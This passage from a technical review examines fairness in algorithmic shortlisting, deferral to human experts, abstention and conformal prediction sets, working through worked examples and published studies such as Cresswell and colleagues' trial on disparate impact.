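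Sampling error may account for some of the measured unfairness. The researchers estimated the rates from 50,000 people, so with 15 levels, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have about 170 people per level. Its estimated rates could be off by several percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two similar levels by chance.

### Limiting the share of unqualified candidates

CSS ensures that a shortlist contains enough qualified people but doesn't limit how many unqualified people it includes. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) presents conformal selection, a method that finds as many qualified candidates as it can while keeping the false discovery rate at or below a limit $q$. This rate is the average share of a shortlist that is unqualified.

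Ordinary prediction sets don't provide this control. Jin and Candès used them to look for molecules active against HIV in a collection where only 3% were active, and selected every molecule whose set contained only the label "active". About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive with 90% coverage, and more than 35% were inactive even with 99% coverage. Coverage of 90% allows errors on 10% of all molecules, which is more than the 3% that are active.

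For candidates who are either qualified or not, and scores without ties, conformal selection works as follows:

1. For each new candidate, count the unqualified calibration candidates with a higher score. Add 1 and divide by $n + 1$ to get the candidate's p-value.
2. Find the largest number $r$ such that at least $r$ of the $m$ new candidates have p-values of at most $qr/m$.
3. Shortlist the candidates whose p-values are at most $qr/m$.

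Steps 2 and 3 are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. Suppose there are 999 calibration candidates, 100 new ones, and $q = 0.2$. A shortlist of ten requires p-values of at most 0.02, so at most 19 unqualified calibration candidates can score above each person on it. At that 2% rate, about two unqualified people in a pool of 100 would score high enough to make the list, which is 20% of its ten places.

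If new and past candidates are exchangeable, the false discovery rate stays at or below $q$ without an extra margin for sampling error, but the shortlist may miss most of the qualified candidates. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected about 26 of the roughly 8,200 HIV test molecules and found 8% of the active ones. With $q = 0.5$, it selected 240 and found 41% of the active ones. In a small recruitment dataset, it found nearly all the successful applicants at $q = 0.2$, but each run tested only 43 applicants, and "qualified" meant having received a job offer.

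An empty shortlist counts as having no errors, so the false discovery rate can understate the error rate in the lists that do contain candidates. If half of all pools produce an empty list and the other half produce lists in which 40% of candidates are unqualified, the false discovery rate is 20%. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) proves that the false discovery rate and the actual error rate among selected patients differ noticeably only when the method rarely selects anyone. The paper also extends the method to patients who leave a study before their outcome is known.

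To protect qualified applicants, Jin and Candès suggest reversing the method so that it limits the share of qualified people among rejected applicants. This protection is weak when few applicants are qualified. If 5% of the pool is qualified, an employer could reject everyone and still meet a 5% limit.

### Conformal selection in 2025 and 2026

*Diversifying Conformal Selections* (Nair, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts conformal selection to look for the most diverse shortlist within the limit on false discoveries. One measure of diversity it uses is the least represented group's share of the list. Removing people from the largest group increases that share but can break the limit. If two of ten people on a list are unqualified, removing two qualified people raises the unqualified share from 20% to 25%. The method therefore requires stronger evidence for each candidate as the list gets shorter.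 On a hiring dataset, it produced more diverse lists than ordinary conformal selection with the same limit, and loosening the limit increased diversity further. Unlike CSS (Diversity), the method doesn't guarantee a number of qualified people from each group.

Applicants often arrive one by one. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) assigns each arrival to a shortlist or a waiting list. On 400 test applicants from a public recruitment dataset, its error rate stayed close to the 20% target throughout. *ACS* (2025) lets an organisation use the results of its first reviews to improve the model, then continue selecting while still controlling the error rate. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) removes the need to fix the error rate in advance.

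*Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) addresses errors in calibration labels, which earlier work on conformal selection had not covered. Such errors are likely in hiring, where a past job offer shows only that somebody judged the applicant qualified.

### Candidates nobody examined

All these methods require labels showing whether the calibration candidates were qualified, including those with low scores. But a hospital that examines only shortlisted patients never learns whether the others would have qualified. This selective-labels problem also affects fraud review, and diagnostic research has long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes.

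Leaving the unexamined patients out of the calibration data can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the hospital screened 10,000 patients, examined the 2,000 with the highest scores and found 400 qualified. If it calibrates CSS on those 2,000, with a target of three qualified patients per 100 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold has to keep 115 of the 400. Those 115 came from 10,000 patients, so the shortlist from a new pool of 100 will contain only about 1.2 qualified patients on average.

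Counting unexamined patients as unqualified is safer for CSS because it can only underestimate the number of qualified people above a threshold. The guarantee still holds, though the shortlists may be longer than necessary. Conformal selection's limit on unqualified people also holds. The reversed version is meant to protect qualified people, but its limit does not hold because it counts every qualified patient whom nobody examined as correctly rejected.

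A classifier trained on the same labels would learn that people like those it rejected are unqualified. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, recommends marking such outcomes as missing instead of negative. Dropping the rejected cases from training is also risky. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only people who turn out to be successes, so retraining on the accepted cases reinforces its existing rule.

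Fairness checks have the same weakness. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), comparing groups only among accepted people misses disparities among the rejected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites lending research in which tests on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of accuracy and fairness across all applicants. Statistical corrections exist, but they require assumptions about why outcomes are missing. A hospital could avoid most of these assumptions by also examining a random sample of low-scoring patients, though this would use some of the staff time that screening is supposed to save.

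### From shortlist to decision

The guarantees cover who is on the shortlist, not whom the reviewers choose from it. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the qualified candidates they see, they will find an average of 2.4 on a shortlist that contains three. Longer lists from more generous thresholds could lower that share if reviewers spend less time on each person, which would offset part of the benefit of those thresholds. The tests of CSS, the within-group repair and conformal selection all used existing records and involved no reviewers.

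Evidence from real hiring is limited. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied recommendations from pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants with games, but had no data on how hiring managers used them or whether the rejected applicants would have done well. It describes earlier findings as mixed. In some studies, following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional applicants, while another found that human decisions were more discriminatory with such recommendations than without them.

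*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a database of CVs, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. Recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than lists from automatic matching alone, and they were fairer when recruiters deliberated more. These recruiters could search the whole database, but reviewers who see only a shortlist can't bring back anyone the model left out.

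## How abstention and deferral affect groups differently

Fairness was one of the original reasons for learning to defer. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017; published version 2018) argue that a system should take into account the human's biases as well as the model's uncertainty. If a doctor is biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor, even when it is unsure about them.

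### A penalty on the final decisions

For each case, the system gives a probability $\hat y_M$ that the label is positive and a probability $\pi$ of deferring. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\pi)\,\ell(y, \hat y_M) + \pi\,\ell(y, \hat y_D) + \gamma\pi\big] + \alpha_{\text{fair}}\, D,$$

where $\ell$ is cross-entropy, $\hat y_D$ is the human's prediction and $\gamma$ is the price of deferring. The last term penalises differences between two groups in the rates of false positives (FPR) and false negatives (FNR):

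$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\text{FPR}_0 - \text{FPR}_1| + |\text{FNR}_0 - \text{FNR}_1|\big).$$

If the groups' false-positive rates are 10% and 20% and their false-negative rates are 30% and 24%, $D$ is 0.08. When $D$ is zero, the system satisfies equalised odds. The rates describe the final decisions, whoever makes them, so training can reduce a gap by changing the model's answers or which cases go to the human.

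Suppose a model misses the same share of sick patients in two groups, and the system defers the 30% of sick patients it is least sure about. The model would miss 40% of these in either group, while the human would miss 10% in group 1 and 50% in group 2. Deferring lowers group 1's miss rate by 9 percentage points and raises group 2's by 3, which creates a 12-point gap. The optimal deferral rule, which compares the human's accuracy with the model's, would defer only group 1's cases. Group 2's miss rate would then stay the same, but the gap would still be 9 points. If the model is fixed, a fairness penalty can close this gap only by deferring fewer of group 1's cases, which raises group 1's miss rate without lowering group 2's.

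A gap can appear even if neither the human nor the model favours a group. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) gives an example with four equally common types of applicant, all qualified.

| | Group 1, type a | Group 1, type b | Group 2, type c | Group 2, type d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | yes | no | yes | no |
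| Human accepts | no | yes | yes | no |

The model and the human each accept half of each group. The most accurate system defers type b to the human and leaves type a to the model, so it accepts everyone in group 1 but half of group 2. Group 1 benefits because the model and the human make different errors there, while in group 2 they make the same ones. This system is 75% accurate, while any system that treats the two groups equally is 50% accurate.

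### Three simulated decision makers

Madras and colleagues tested their method on two datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants. The task was to predict who would reoffend, and the groups were black and non-black defendants. In Heritage Health, the task was to predict whether patients had other serious conditions, and the groups were patients over and under 70.

The human decision makers were neural networks that had information the model lacked. On COMPAS, they knew whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime, which no judge could know in advance. There were three kinds:

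- The accurate decision maker had an error rate of 24% on COMPAS and 16% on Heritage Health, compared with 29% and 21% for the model. Its training ignored fairness.
- The biased one had a negative fairness penalty in training, which rewarded it for treating the groups differently.
- The inconsistent one gave the opposite answer 30% of the time for younger defendants or male patients, which made it less accurate overall than the model.

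The comparison method applied a constant penalty for deferring, as Chow's rule does. With the accurate decision maker, learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness, mainly by improving fairness. With the biased decision maker, it kept its advantage by deferring less overall, usually on fewer than 20% of COMPAS cases, and by deferring at different rates for the two groups.

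When the decision maker was inconsistent, the system deferred more of the cases on which they were reliable. The best combinations of model and decision maker were more accurate than either alone. They also had the highest accuracy for the worst-off of four subgroups, so the gain in average accuracy didn't come from lower accuracy for that subgroup. Madras and colleagues plot most of these results as curves without stating the numbers. The experiments compare training methods, so they don't isolate how much harm deferring to a biased human causes.

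### When abstaining widens the gap

Abstention can affect groups differently before any human is involved. For example, a model that abstains when it is not confident might decide 80% of group 1's cases but only 40% of group 2's.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on confident cases | 96% | 80% |
| Accuracy on unsure cases | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the model answers everything | 88.8% | 74.0% |
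| Share without an answer if it abstains | 20% | 60% |

Abstaining raises accuracy on the answered cases in both groups, to 96% and 80%, but widens the gap between them from 14.8 to 16 points. It also leaves three times as many people without an answer in group 2 as in group 1.

Suppose a human decides the deferred cases and is right on 80% of them in group 1 and 75% in group 2. Overall accuracy is then 92.8% for group 1 and 77.0% for group 2, a gap of 15.8 percentage points. This gap is a point wider than with the model alone, even though the human is more accurate than the model on both groups' deferred cases. If the human got all of group 2's deferred cases right, that group's accuracy would still be only 92%, because the model's confident errors, which make up 8% of the group's cases, are never deferred.

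Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain such results through the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its prediction is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. For two labels, they define confidence as $\tfrac12 \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted label. It is 0 at $p = 0.5$ and 1 at about $p = 0.88$. If the model abstains below a threshold $\tau$, its accuracy on the answered cases is

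$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(\text{margin} \ge \tau)}{P(\text{margin} \ge \tau) + P(\text{margin} \le -\tau)}.$$

Jones and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed margins and a wider family of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and decreases it if it starts below.

How much accuracy rises depends on the spread of the margins. Suppose both groups have normally distributed margins. In group 1 the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the model is 93.3% accurate. In group 2 it is 69.1% accurate, a gap of 24.2 points. With a threshold of 1, group 1's accuracy rises to 99.1%, while group 2's depends on its spread:

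| Standard deviation in group 2 | Share of group 2 answered | Accuracy on those cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 91.5% | 7.6 points |
| 1 | 38% | 82.2% | 16.9 points |
| 4 | 83% | 72.5% | 26.6 points |

When the spread is wide, many errors are confident ones, which abstention doesn't remove. With a narrow spread, abstention removes most errors, but here it does so by leaving 93% of group 2 without an answer.

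Jones and colleagues also compare each selective classifier with a reference that has the same total numbers of right and wrong answers, spread without regard to group. In the first example, with groups of equal size, the reference would be 94.6% accurate for group 1 and 86.3% for group 2, a gap of 8.3 points instead of 16. They prove that, for a family of bell-shaped distributions that differ only in location and spread, a classifier can match the reference for the worse-off group at every threshold only if that group's margins are less spread out than the others'.

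### Results on five datasets

Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets where models tend to rely on a misleading shortcut. For instance, chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung often show a chest tube used to treat it. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The other tasks were to identify toxic comments, types of bird, logical relations between sentences, and hair colour in photographs, where gender was the shortcut. Each group was a combination of a label and a shortcut, such as patients with fluid but no chest tube or other support device.

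Abstention raised average accuracy on every dataset. On the photographs, however, it lowered accuracy for the worst-off group, because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was confident. On the sentence pairs, answering only half the cases raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On the other three datasets, the worst-off group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. All five classifiers did worse for this group than the reference did.

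As a remedy, Jones and colleagues tested group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model to minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss. This made the groups' accuracies and margins much more similar before any abstention. Abstaining then consistently raised the worst-off group's accuracy, at a rate close to the reference's. The method requires group labels for the training cases but not for new cases. Jones and colleagues leave to future work the downsides of abstaining and whether it is fair for the model to answer a different share of cases in each group.

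### Several experts with different biases

When several experts are available, a system can also learn whose judgement to use for each group. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, train a model together with a rule that weights the model and each expert for every case, and a weighted vote decides the answer.

If $L_z$ is the average loss in group $z$, the balanced version minimises $\sum_z L_z$, and the minimax version minimises $\max_z L_z$. Suppose a change lowers the loss by 0.02 for a group with 80% of the cases and raises it by 0.05 for the other 20%. Ordinary training accepts this change because the average loss over all cases falls by 0.006. The balanced version rejects it because the sum of the group losses rises by 0.03. The minimax version also rejects it if the smaller group already had the higher loss.

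Keswani and colleagues studied the detection of offensive language in tweets, some of which a dialect classifier had identified as African-American English. One test used 20 simulated experts, 15 of them less accurate on African-American English tweets and five less accurate on the others. In another, 170 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled 1,471 tweets.

| Method | Simulated experts: African-American English | Simulated experts: other tweets | Real workers: African-American English | Real workers: other tweets |
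|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96% | 86% | 80% | 76% |
| Joint training, no fairness term | 97% | 89% | 83% | 87% |
| Balanced | 98% | 92% | 81% | 87% |
| Minimax | 97% | 98% | 83% | 87% |

With simulated experts, adding a fairness term didn't reduce overall accuracy, which was 92% without one, 94% with the balanced version and 98% with the minimax version. With real workers, overall accuracy was 85%, 84% and 85%, and the fairness terms didn't narrow the gap between groups, which was 4 points without them, 6 with the balanced version and 4 with the minimax version. The standard errors of 2 to 4 points are too large to rank these methods.

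Consulting people raised accuracy by 3 points for tweets in African-American English and by 11 points for the other tweets. As a result, accuracy for African-American English went from 4 points higher than for the other tweets to 4 points lower.

The workers' biases were also less one-sided than those of the simulated experts. Of the 170 workers, 75 were more accurate on tweets in African-American English and 92 on the other tweets, with an average gap of 7 to 9 points in each group. Each worker had labelled few tweets, which made it hard to learn which kinds of tweets each one labelled well. When Keswani and colleagues limited how many workers the system could consult per tweet, it needed about 60 to at least match the model alone. A majority vote of everyone who had labelled a tweet was 87% accurate, slightly better than any of the trained systems.

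### The best rule under a constraint

Charusaie and Samadi's method sets an explicit limit on unfairness and finds the most accurate system within it. Suppose a lender has to keep the difference between two groups' approval rates below a limit. The optimal rule computes three scores for each applicant and takes the action with the highest:

- Reject: $P(Y=0 \mid x)$
- Approve: $P(Y=1 \mid x) - k s$
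- Defer: $P(M=Y \mid x) - k s\, P(M=1 \mid x)$

Here $Y = 1$ means the applicant would repay, and $M = 1$ means the loan officer would approve. The value of $s$ is positive for the group with the higher approval rate and negative for the other. The constant $k$ is just large enough to meet the limit.

Two applicants, one from each group, each have a 60% chance of repaying. For each applicant, the loan officer has a 65% chance of being right and a 40% chance of approving. Without the limit on approval rates, both applications go to the officer. With the limit, if $ks$ is 0.1 for the group with more approvals and −0.1 for the other, the applicant from the first group scores 0.50 for approval and 0.61 for deferral, so the officer still decides. The other applicant scores 0.70 for approval and 0.69 for deferral, so the system approves the loan at once. The limit therefore also changes who waits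 for a review.

The same approach handles equalised odds and limits on the share of cases deferred. To enforce a limit on deferral, it subtracts a further constant from every deferral score, so the system defers fewer cases. Finding the best rule that never randomises is NP-hard under such a limit. Charusaie and Samadi avoid this problem by letting the system choose at random when scores tie.

They tested the method on COMPAS using real human judgements from people who read descriptions of 1,000 defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend. It produced smaller differences between white and non-white defendants than the 2017 method and a version of Mozannar and colleagues' method with shifted thresholds, though it wasn't necessarily more accurate when fairness was ignored. On US Census income data, they simulated an expert who was 85% accurate for white people and 60% for others. The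 system stayed within its limits on equalised odds on new data. Tighter fairness limits lowered accuracy in this experiment, but the paper shows by how much only in a chart.

In the lending example, the rule also uses the applicant's group at the time of the decision, which a lender may not know or be allowed to use. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) proposes a method for medical images that doesn't need this information. The paper also points out that existing fairness benchmarks for medical imaging don't account for deferral and workload, so they can't measure whether a combined system is fair.

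### Unequal delay and scrutiny

Measures of error don't include the burden of being deferred. In the worked example with the human, 60% of group 2 and 20% of group 1 wait for a decision. If a review takes three days, the average wait is 1.8 days in group 2 and 0.6 days in group 1. The wait may be a real burden for a bank customer whose payment is on hold, whereas a patient may prefer that a radiologist look at an X-ray.

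Equalising the burden can widen the accuracy gap. If the system deferred only 20% of group 2's cases, chosen at random from the uncertain ones, that group's accuracy would fall from 77% to 75%, and the gap would grow from 15.8 to 17.8 points. A designer therefore has to decide which inequality matters more in a given setting.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities because models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups. In the form of abstention it studies, a human decision maker makes every decision but doesn't see the model's prediction when the model is too uncertain. The decision maker would then decide without the model's help more often for people from under-represented groups. This protects them from unreliable advice but exposes them more to the decision maker's own biases.

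Some fairness goals may require abstention. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier can't always satisfy criteria such as equalised odds if it has to decide every case. It also cites a 2024 method by Yin and colleagues that balances abstention across groups. But it notes that such methods usually check only broad groups, so abstention rates could be similar for men and women overall but high for older women.

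Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could also discriminate deliberately, using uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve. Soen and colleagues add that the pattern of deferrals in a loan system could compromise privacy by revealing applicants' demographic group. In the worked example, if the groups are equally large, 75% of the people the system defers belong to group 2.

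### Effects on the human reviewer

An uneven mix of deferred cases can also change how well people judge them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied imbalances between labels, not demographic groups. In a chest X-ray dataset, only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Three deferral methods set to defer about 10% of all images deferred 38% to 48% of the images that showed one. In other datasets, making a label rarer in the training data increased its share of the deferred cases. With galaxy images, for example, the label's share of the cases deferred by one method rose from 51% to 90%.

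They then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not. People who saw a very uneven mix were less accurate on the more common type than those who saw a more balanced mix, whichever type was more common. Exploratory analyses suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after a long run of the same one, as students can in multiple-choice tests.

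The participants didn't need expertise, so the effect may differ for radiologists, who are used to rare conditions. But if it occurs in practice, it is another reason a clinician's recorded decisions may poorly predict decisions on deferred cases, even under rules that aim for fairness.

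## How prediction sets affect groups differently

Prediction sets can also help one group more than another. Their coverage guarantee holds only on average, so coverage can be lower for some groups. The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this remedy in a randomised trial and found that it made the benefits of prediction sets less equal.

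### Equal coverage for every group

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2020), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed equal coverage as a standard of fairness. Their standard, Equalized Coverage, requires

$$P\big(Y \in C(X, A) \mid A = a\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every group } a,$$

where $A$ is the person's group. The system meets it by dividing the calibration set by group and computing a threshold for each, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction.

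Suppose a clinic has nine calibration cases from each of two groups, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The model finds group 2 harder.

| | Scores of the calibration cases | Threshold | Probability a label needs to enter the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group 2 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.92, 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Both together | all 18 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

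With the shared threshold, the prediction sets include the correct label for all nine cases in group 1 but only seven in group 2. For the ambiguous photograph, with probabilities of 0.55 for melanoma, 0.35 for psoriasis and 0.10 for eczema, the set contains melanoma and psoriasis for patients in either group. With separate thresholds, the doctor sees only melanoma for a patient in group 1 and all three labels for a patient in group 2.

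Romano and colleagues regard this difference as useful information. They want to separate the statistical problem of assessing risk from the policy problem of deciding what to do about it. In their view, an algorithm's output should accurately reflect its uncertainty, and a stated coverage of 90% should hold for every group. If the model works badly for a group, longer sets or wider ranges make that visible and may prompt somebody to collect better data. They caution against forcing the ranges to be equally long, which could hide the problem or make predictions for one group needlessly vague. They treat coverage as a requirement, like the limit on false positives in a hypothesis test, and compare length to the test's power, which is desirable but not required.

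One case study used a survey with 15,656 usable records to predict how much medical care people used, with a target of 90% coverage. A standard conformal method with one shared threshold gave everyone a range of the same length, 2.91 on a logarithmic scale, and covered 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. Using a separate threshold for each group brought both coverage figures to about 90%, but the average range length became 2.74 for non-white people and 3.15 for white people.

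The standard is still in use. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) calls it a "pragmatic compromise" between marginal and conditional coverage.

### From coverage to accuracy

Equal coverage is a form of procedural fairness, which concerns how a system treats people. Cresswell and colleagues contrast this with substantive fairness, which concerns outcomes. To assess outcomes, they compare how much a kind of prediction set raises the accuracy of a person's decisions for each group. If accuracy rises from 80% to 88% for one group and from 70% to 72% for another, the disparate impact is the difference between these gains, or 6 percentage points.

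They expected equal coverage to increase this difference. A shared threshold tends to give the harder group too little coverage and the easier group too much. Equalising coverage with the same model and score means adding labels to the harder group's sets and removing some from the easier group's. In the earlier trial of sets as advice, people did best with short sets, especially those with one label. Equal coverage would therefore reduce the help given to the harder group, which needs it most.

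### The trial

The researchers pre-registered their hypotheses and recruited 600 people through Prolific. Each person did one of three tasks:

- Images: name the occupation of someone in a photograph shown for one second, with 20 possible labels. The groups were younger, middle-aged, older and unknown age.
- Biographies: name the occupation of the person described, with ten possible labels. The groups were women and men.
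- Voices: name the emotion in an actor's voice, with eight possible labels. The groups were again women and men.

The groups are made up of people in the data, not the participants. For each task, 50 participants had no help and another 150 saw prediction sets, with 50 assigned to each of three kinds. Marginal sets used one conformal threshold for everyone, and group-wise sets used a separate threshold for each group. Average-$k$ sets included every label with a softmax score above a single cut-off, chosen to give sets of $k$ labels on average. The researchers tuned $k$ so that the three kinds had about 90% coverage. Participants could choose labels outside the set, and they learned the right answer after each of 50 test trials. The study collected 30,000 responses.

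The analysis uses odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. For kind of help $t$ and group $a$, the odds ratio is

$$\text{OR}_{t,a} = \frac{p_{t,a}/(1-p_{t,a})}{p_{\text{none},a}/(1-p_{\text{none},a})},$$

where $p_{t,a}$ is the estimated accuracy with that help and $p_{\text{none},a}$ the accuracy without any. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.33, a ratio of 1.56. If it rises from 80% to 84% in another group, the ratio is 1.31. Dividing the larger by the smaller gives 1.19, and the researchers report the highest such figure for any two groups. A value of 1 means that the help raised every group's odds by the same factor. This isn't the same as an equal rise in accuracy: going from 50% to 60% and going from 90% to 93.1% both give an odds ratio of 1.5.

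The estimates come from a regression that accounts for each item's difficulty and for similarities among answers from the same person. An asterisk marks odds ratios that differ from 1 at the 5% significance level.

| Task and group | Average-$k$ | Marginal | Group-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, younger | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37* |
| Images, middle-aged | 1.12 | 1.20* | 1.19 |
| Images, older | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
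| Images, unknown age | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies, women | 1.91* | 1.46* | 1.91* |
| Biographies, men | 1.42* | 1.63* | 1.44* |
| Voices, women | 1.32* | 1.34* | 1.43* |
| Voices, men | 1.30* | 1.36* | 1.12 |

On the image task, the model classified younger people most accurately, and participants' accuracy also improved most for this group with every kind of set. Group-wise sets appear to have made participants worse at classifying older people and people of unknown age, but neither result is significant. Only 91 of the 1,400 test images showed older people, so participants in each arm gave roughly 160 answers about them.

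The next table compares the largest differences between groups.

| Task | Sets | Coverage gap (points) | Size gap (labels) | Largest ratio between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Average-$k$ | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| | Marginal | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Group-wise | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Average-$k$ | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| | Marginal | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Group-wise | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
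| Voices | Average-$k$ | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| | Marginal | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Group-wise | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

On all three tasks, group-wise sets brought coverage closest to equality, but their benefits were less equal than those of marginal sets. The size of this effect is uncertain. Cresswell and colleagues present the largest ratio as a descriptive statistic, without a confidence interval or a test of whether the two kinds of set differ. Sampling error also inflates this ratio, because it can't fall below 1 even if every group benefits equally. If the two kinds of set were equally fair, group-wise sets would still come out worse on all three tasks one time in eight by chance.

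### Would equal set sizes be fairer?

Cresswell and colleagues recommend replacing equal coverage with Equalized Set Size, which requires the average number of labels in a set to be the same for every group. They also suggest equalising how often each group gets a single-label set. Across the nine combinations of task and method, differences in average set size and in the frequency of single-label sets correlated strongly with differences in how much accuracy improved, while differences in coverage did not.

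The trial didn't test this recommendation directly, because no arm was designed to equalise set size. The correlation also depends heavily on the group-wise sets, which had large size gaps on every task. Among the other six combinations in the table, the size gap explains little of the variation in the ratio. On biographies, average-$k$ sets differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet the ratio was 1.34, as high as with group-wise sets. On images, average-$k$ sets had a larger size gap than marginal sets but a lower ratio.

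One reason may be that set sizes can vary differently in two groups with the same average. For example, one group might always get two labels, while another gets one label half the time and three the other half. Only the second group gets single-label sets, which are the most helpful kind. Sets of the same size can also contain different wrong labels, some easier for a person to dismiss than others.

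### Language models in place of people

A limited literature search found no repeat of the trial with new participants. The closest follow-up, *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), shares two authors with the trial and replaces the participants with language models. Collecting 60,000 answers about biographies from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, cost 82 cents, compared with £1,500 for the trial's 30,000 human responses.

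They repeated the three tasks and added a fourth, predicting which of ten income brackets a person falls in, with groups defined by race. They also tested more kinds of set. Label-clustered sets use a separate threshold for each cluster of similarly difficult labels, and the same thresholds apply to people from every group. The table shows the largest ratio between groups.

| Task | People, marginal | People, group-wise | Language model, marginal | Language model, group-wise | Language model, label-clustered |
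|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.09 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Voices | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| Income | – | – | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.07 |

The language models reproduced the human ordering on all three shared tasks. Within each of the four tasks, the ratio tended to be lower for methods with smaller size gaps and higher for methods with smaller coverage gaps. Liu and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for equal set sizes, and favour label-clustered sets as a good compromise between fairness and usefulness.

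The agreement on biographies depends on a statistical adjustment, so this confirmation is weaker than it looks. With the trial's own regression, the language model's ratio was 1.27 for marginal sets and 1.10 for group-wise sets, the reverse of the human result. Liu and colleagues then added a variable for how often the model chose a label from the set, and the order changed to match the human result. They argue that language models rely on the sets more than people do, so a fair comparison has to hold this reliance constant. But they chose the adjustment partly because it reproduced the human pattern, so the match on that task isn't independent evidence. Holding reliance constant can also remove part of the effect under study, because reliance is one of the ways a set affects accuracy.

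The size of the ratio also depends on the language model. With Llama-3.2-3B on biographies, the ratios were 1.50 and 1.66 instead of 1.07 and 1.08, though their order was the same. The measure is unstable too: when the answers were resampled, the ratio for marginal sets on images averaged 1.23, well above the original estimate of 1.09.

The income task shows another problem with the measure, which gives a perfect fairness score to help that makes no difference to any group. Group-wise sets looked slightly fairer than marginal ones on this task, but they averaged 7.2 of the ten possible labels and hardly helped anyone. Accuracy was 14.7% without help, 14.9% with group-wise sets and 20.4% with marginal sets.

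The ratio also does not reflect which group benefits. On images, the language model's accuracy without help differed by 18.0 points between the best and worst groups. Label-clustered sets have a higher ratio than marginal sets, but they reduced this gap to 14.5 points, while marginal sets reduced it only to 16.3. An organisation that wants equally accurate decisions for everyone might therefore prefer label-clustered sets.

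### A small correction with a large effect

Liu and colleagues also report that, on biographies, marginal sets had coverage of 90.9% for women and 88.2% for men. Group-wise calibration, which uses a separate threshold for each group, raised the men's coverage by 2 points. It also increased the average set for a man from 1.70 to 2.03 labels and reduced the share of men with a single-label set from 60% to 29%. The share of women with a single-label set rose from 62% to 65%.

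The score used for this task may explain why the change was so large. The score depends mainly on a label's rank, so a slightly looser threshold can add the second-ranked label to many sets at once, including those where the model is confident. With another score, the same correction might add fewer labels.

The effect would be more visible in a system that acts on single-label sets and passes all other cases to a person. About 71% of the men and 35% of the women would then wait for a review, compared with about 40% and 38% under marginal sets.

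### Differences inside the groups

Equal averages between groups can hide unequal treatment within them. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a comparison of set sizes can even reverse when it accounts for people's occupations. This could happen if, for example, 80% of women and 20% of men worked in an occupation that the model recognises easily.

| | Average set size, women | Average set size, men |
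|---|---|---|
| Easy occupation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Hard occupation | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Overall | 1.76 | 2.64 |

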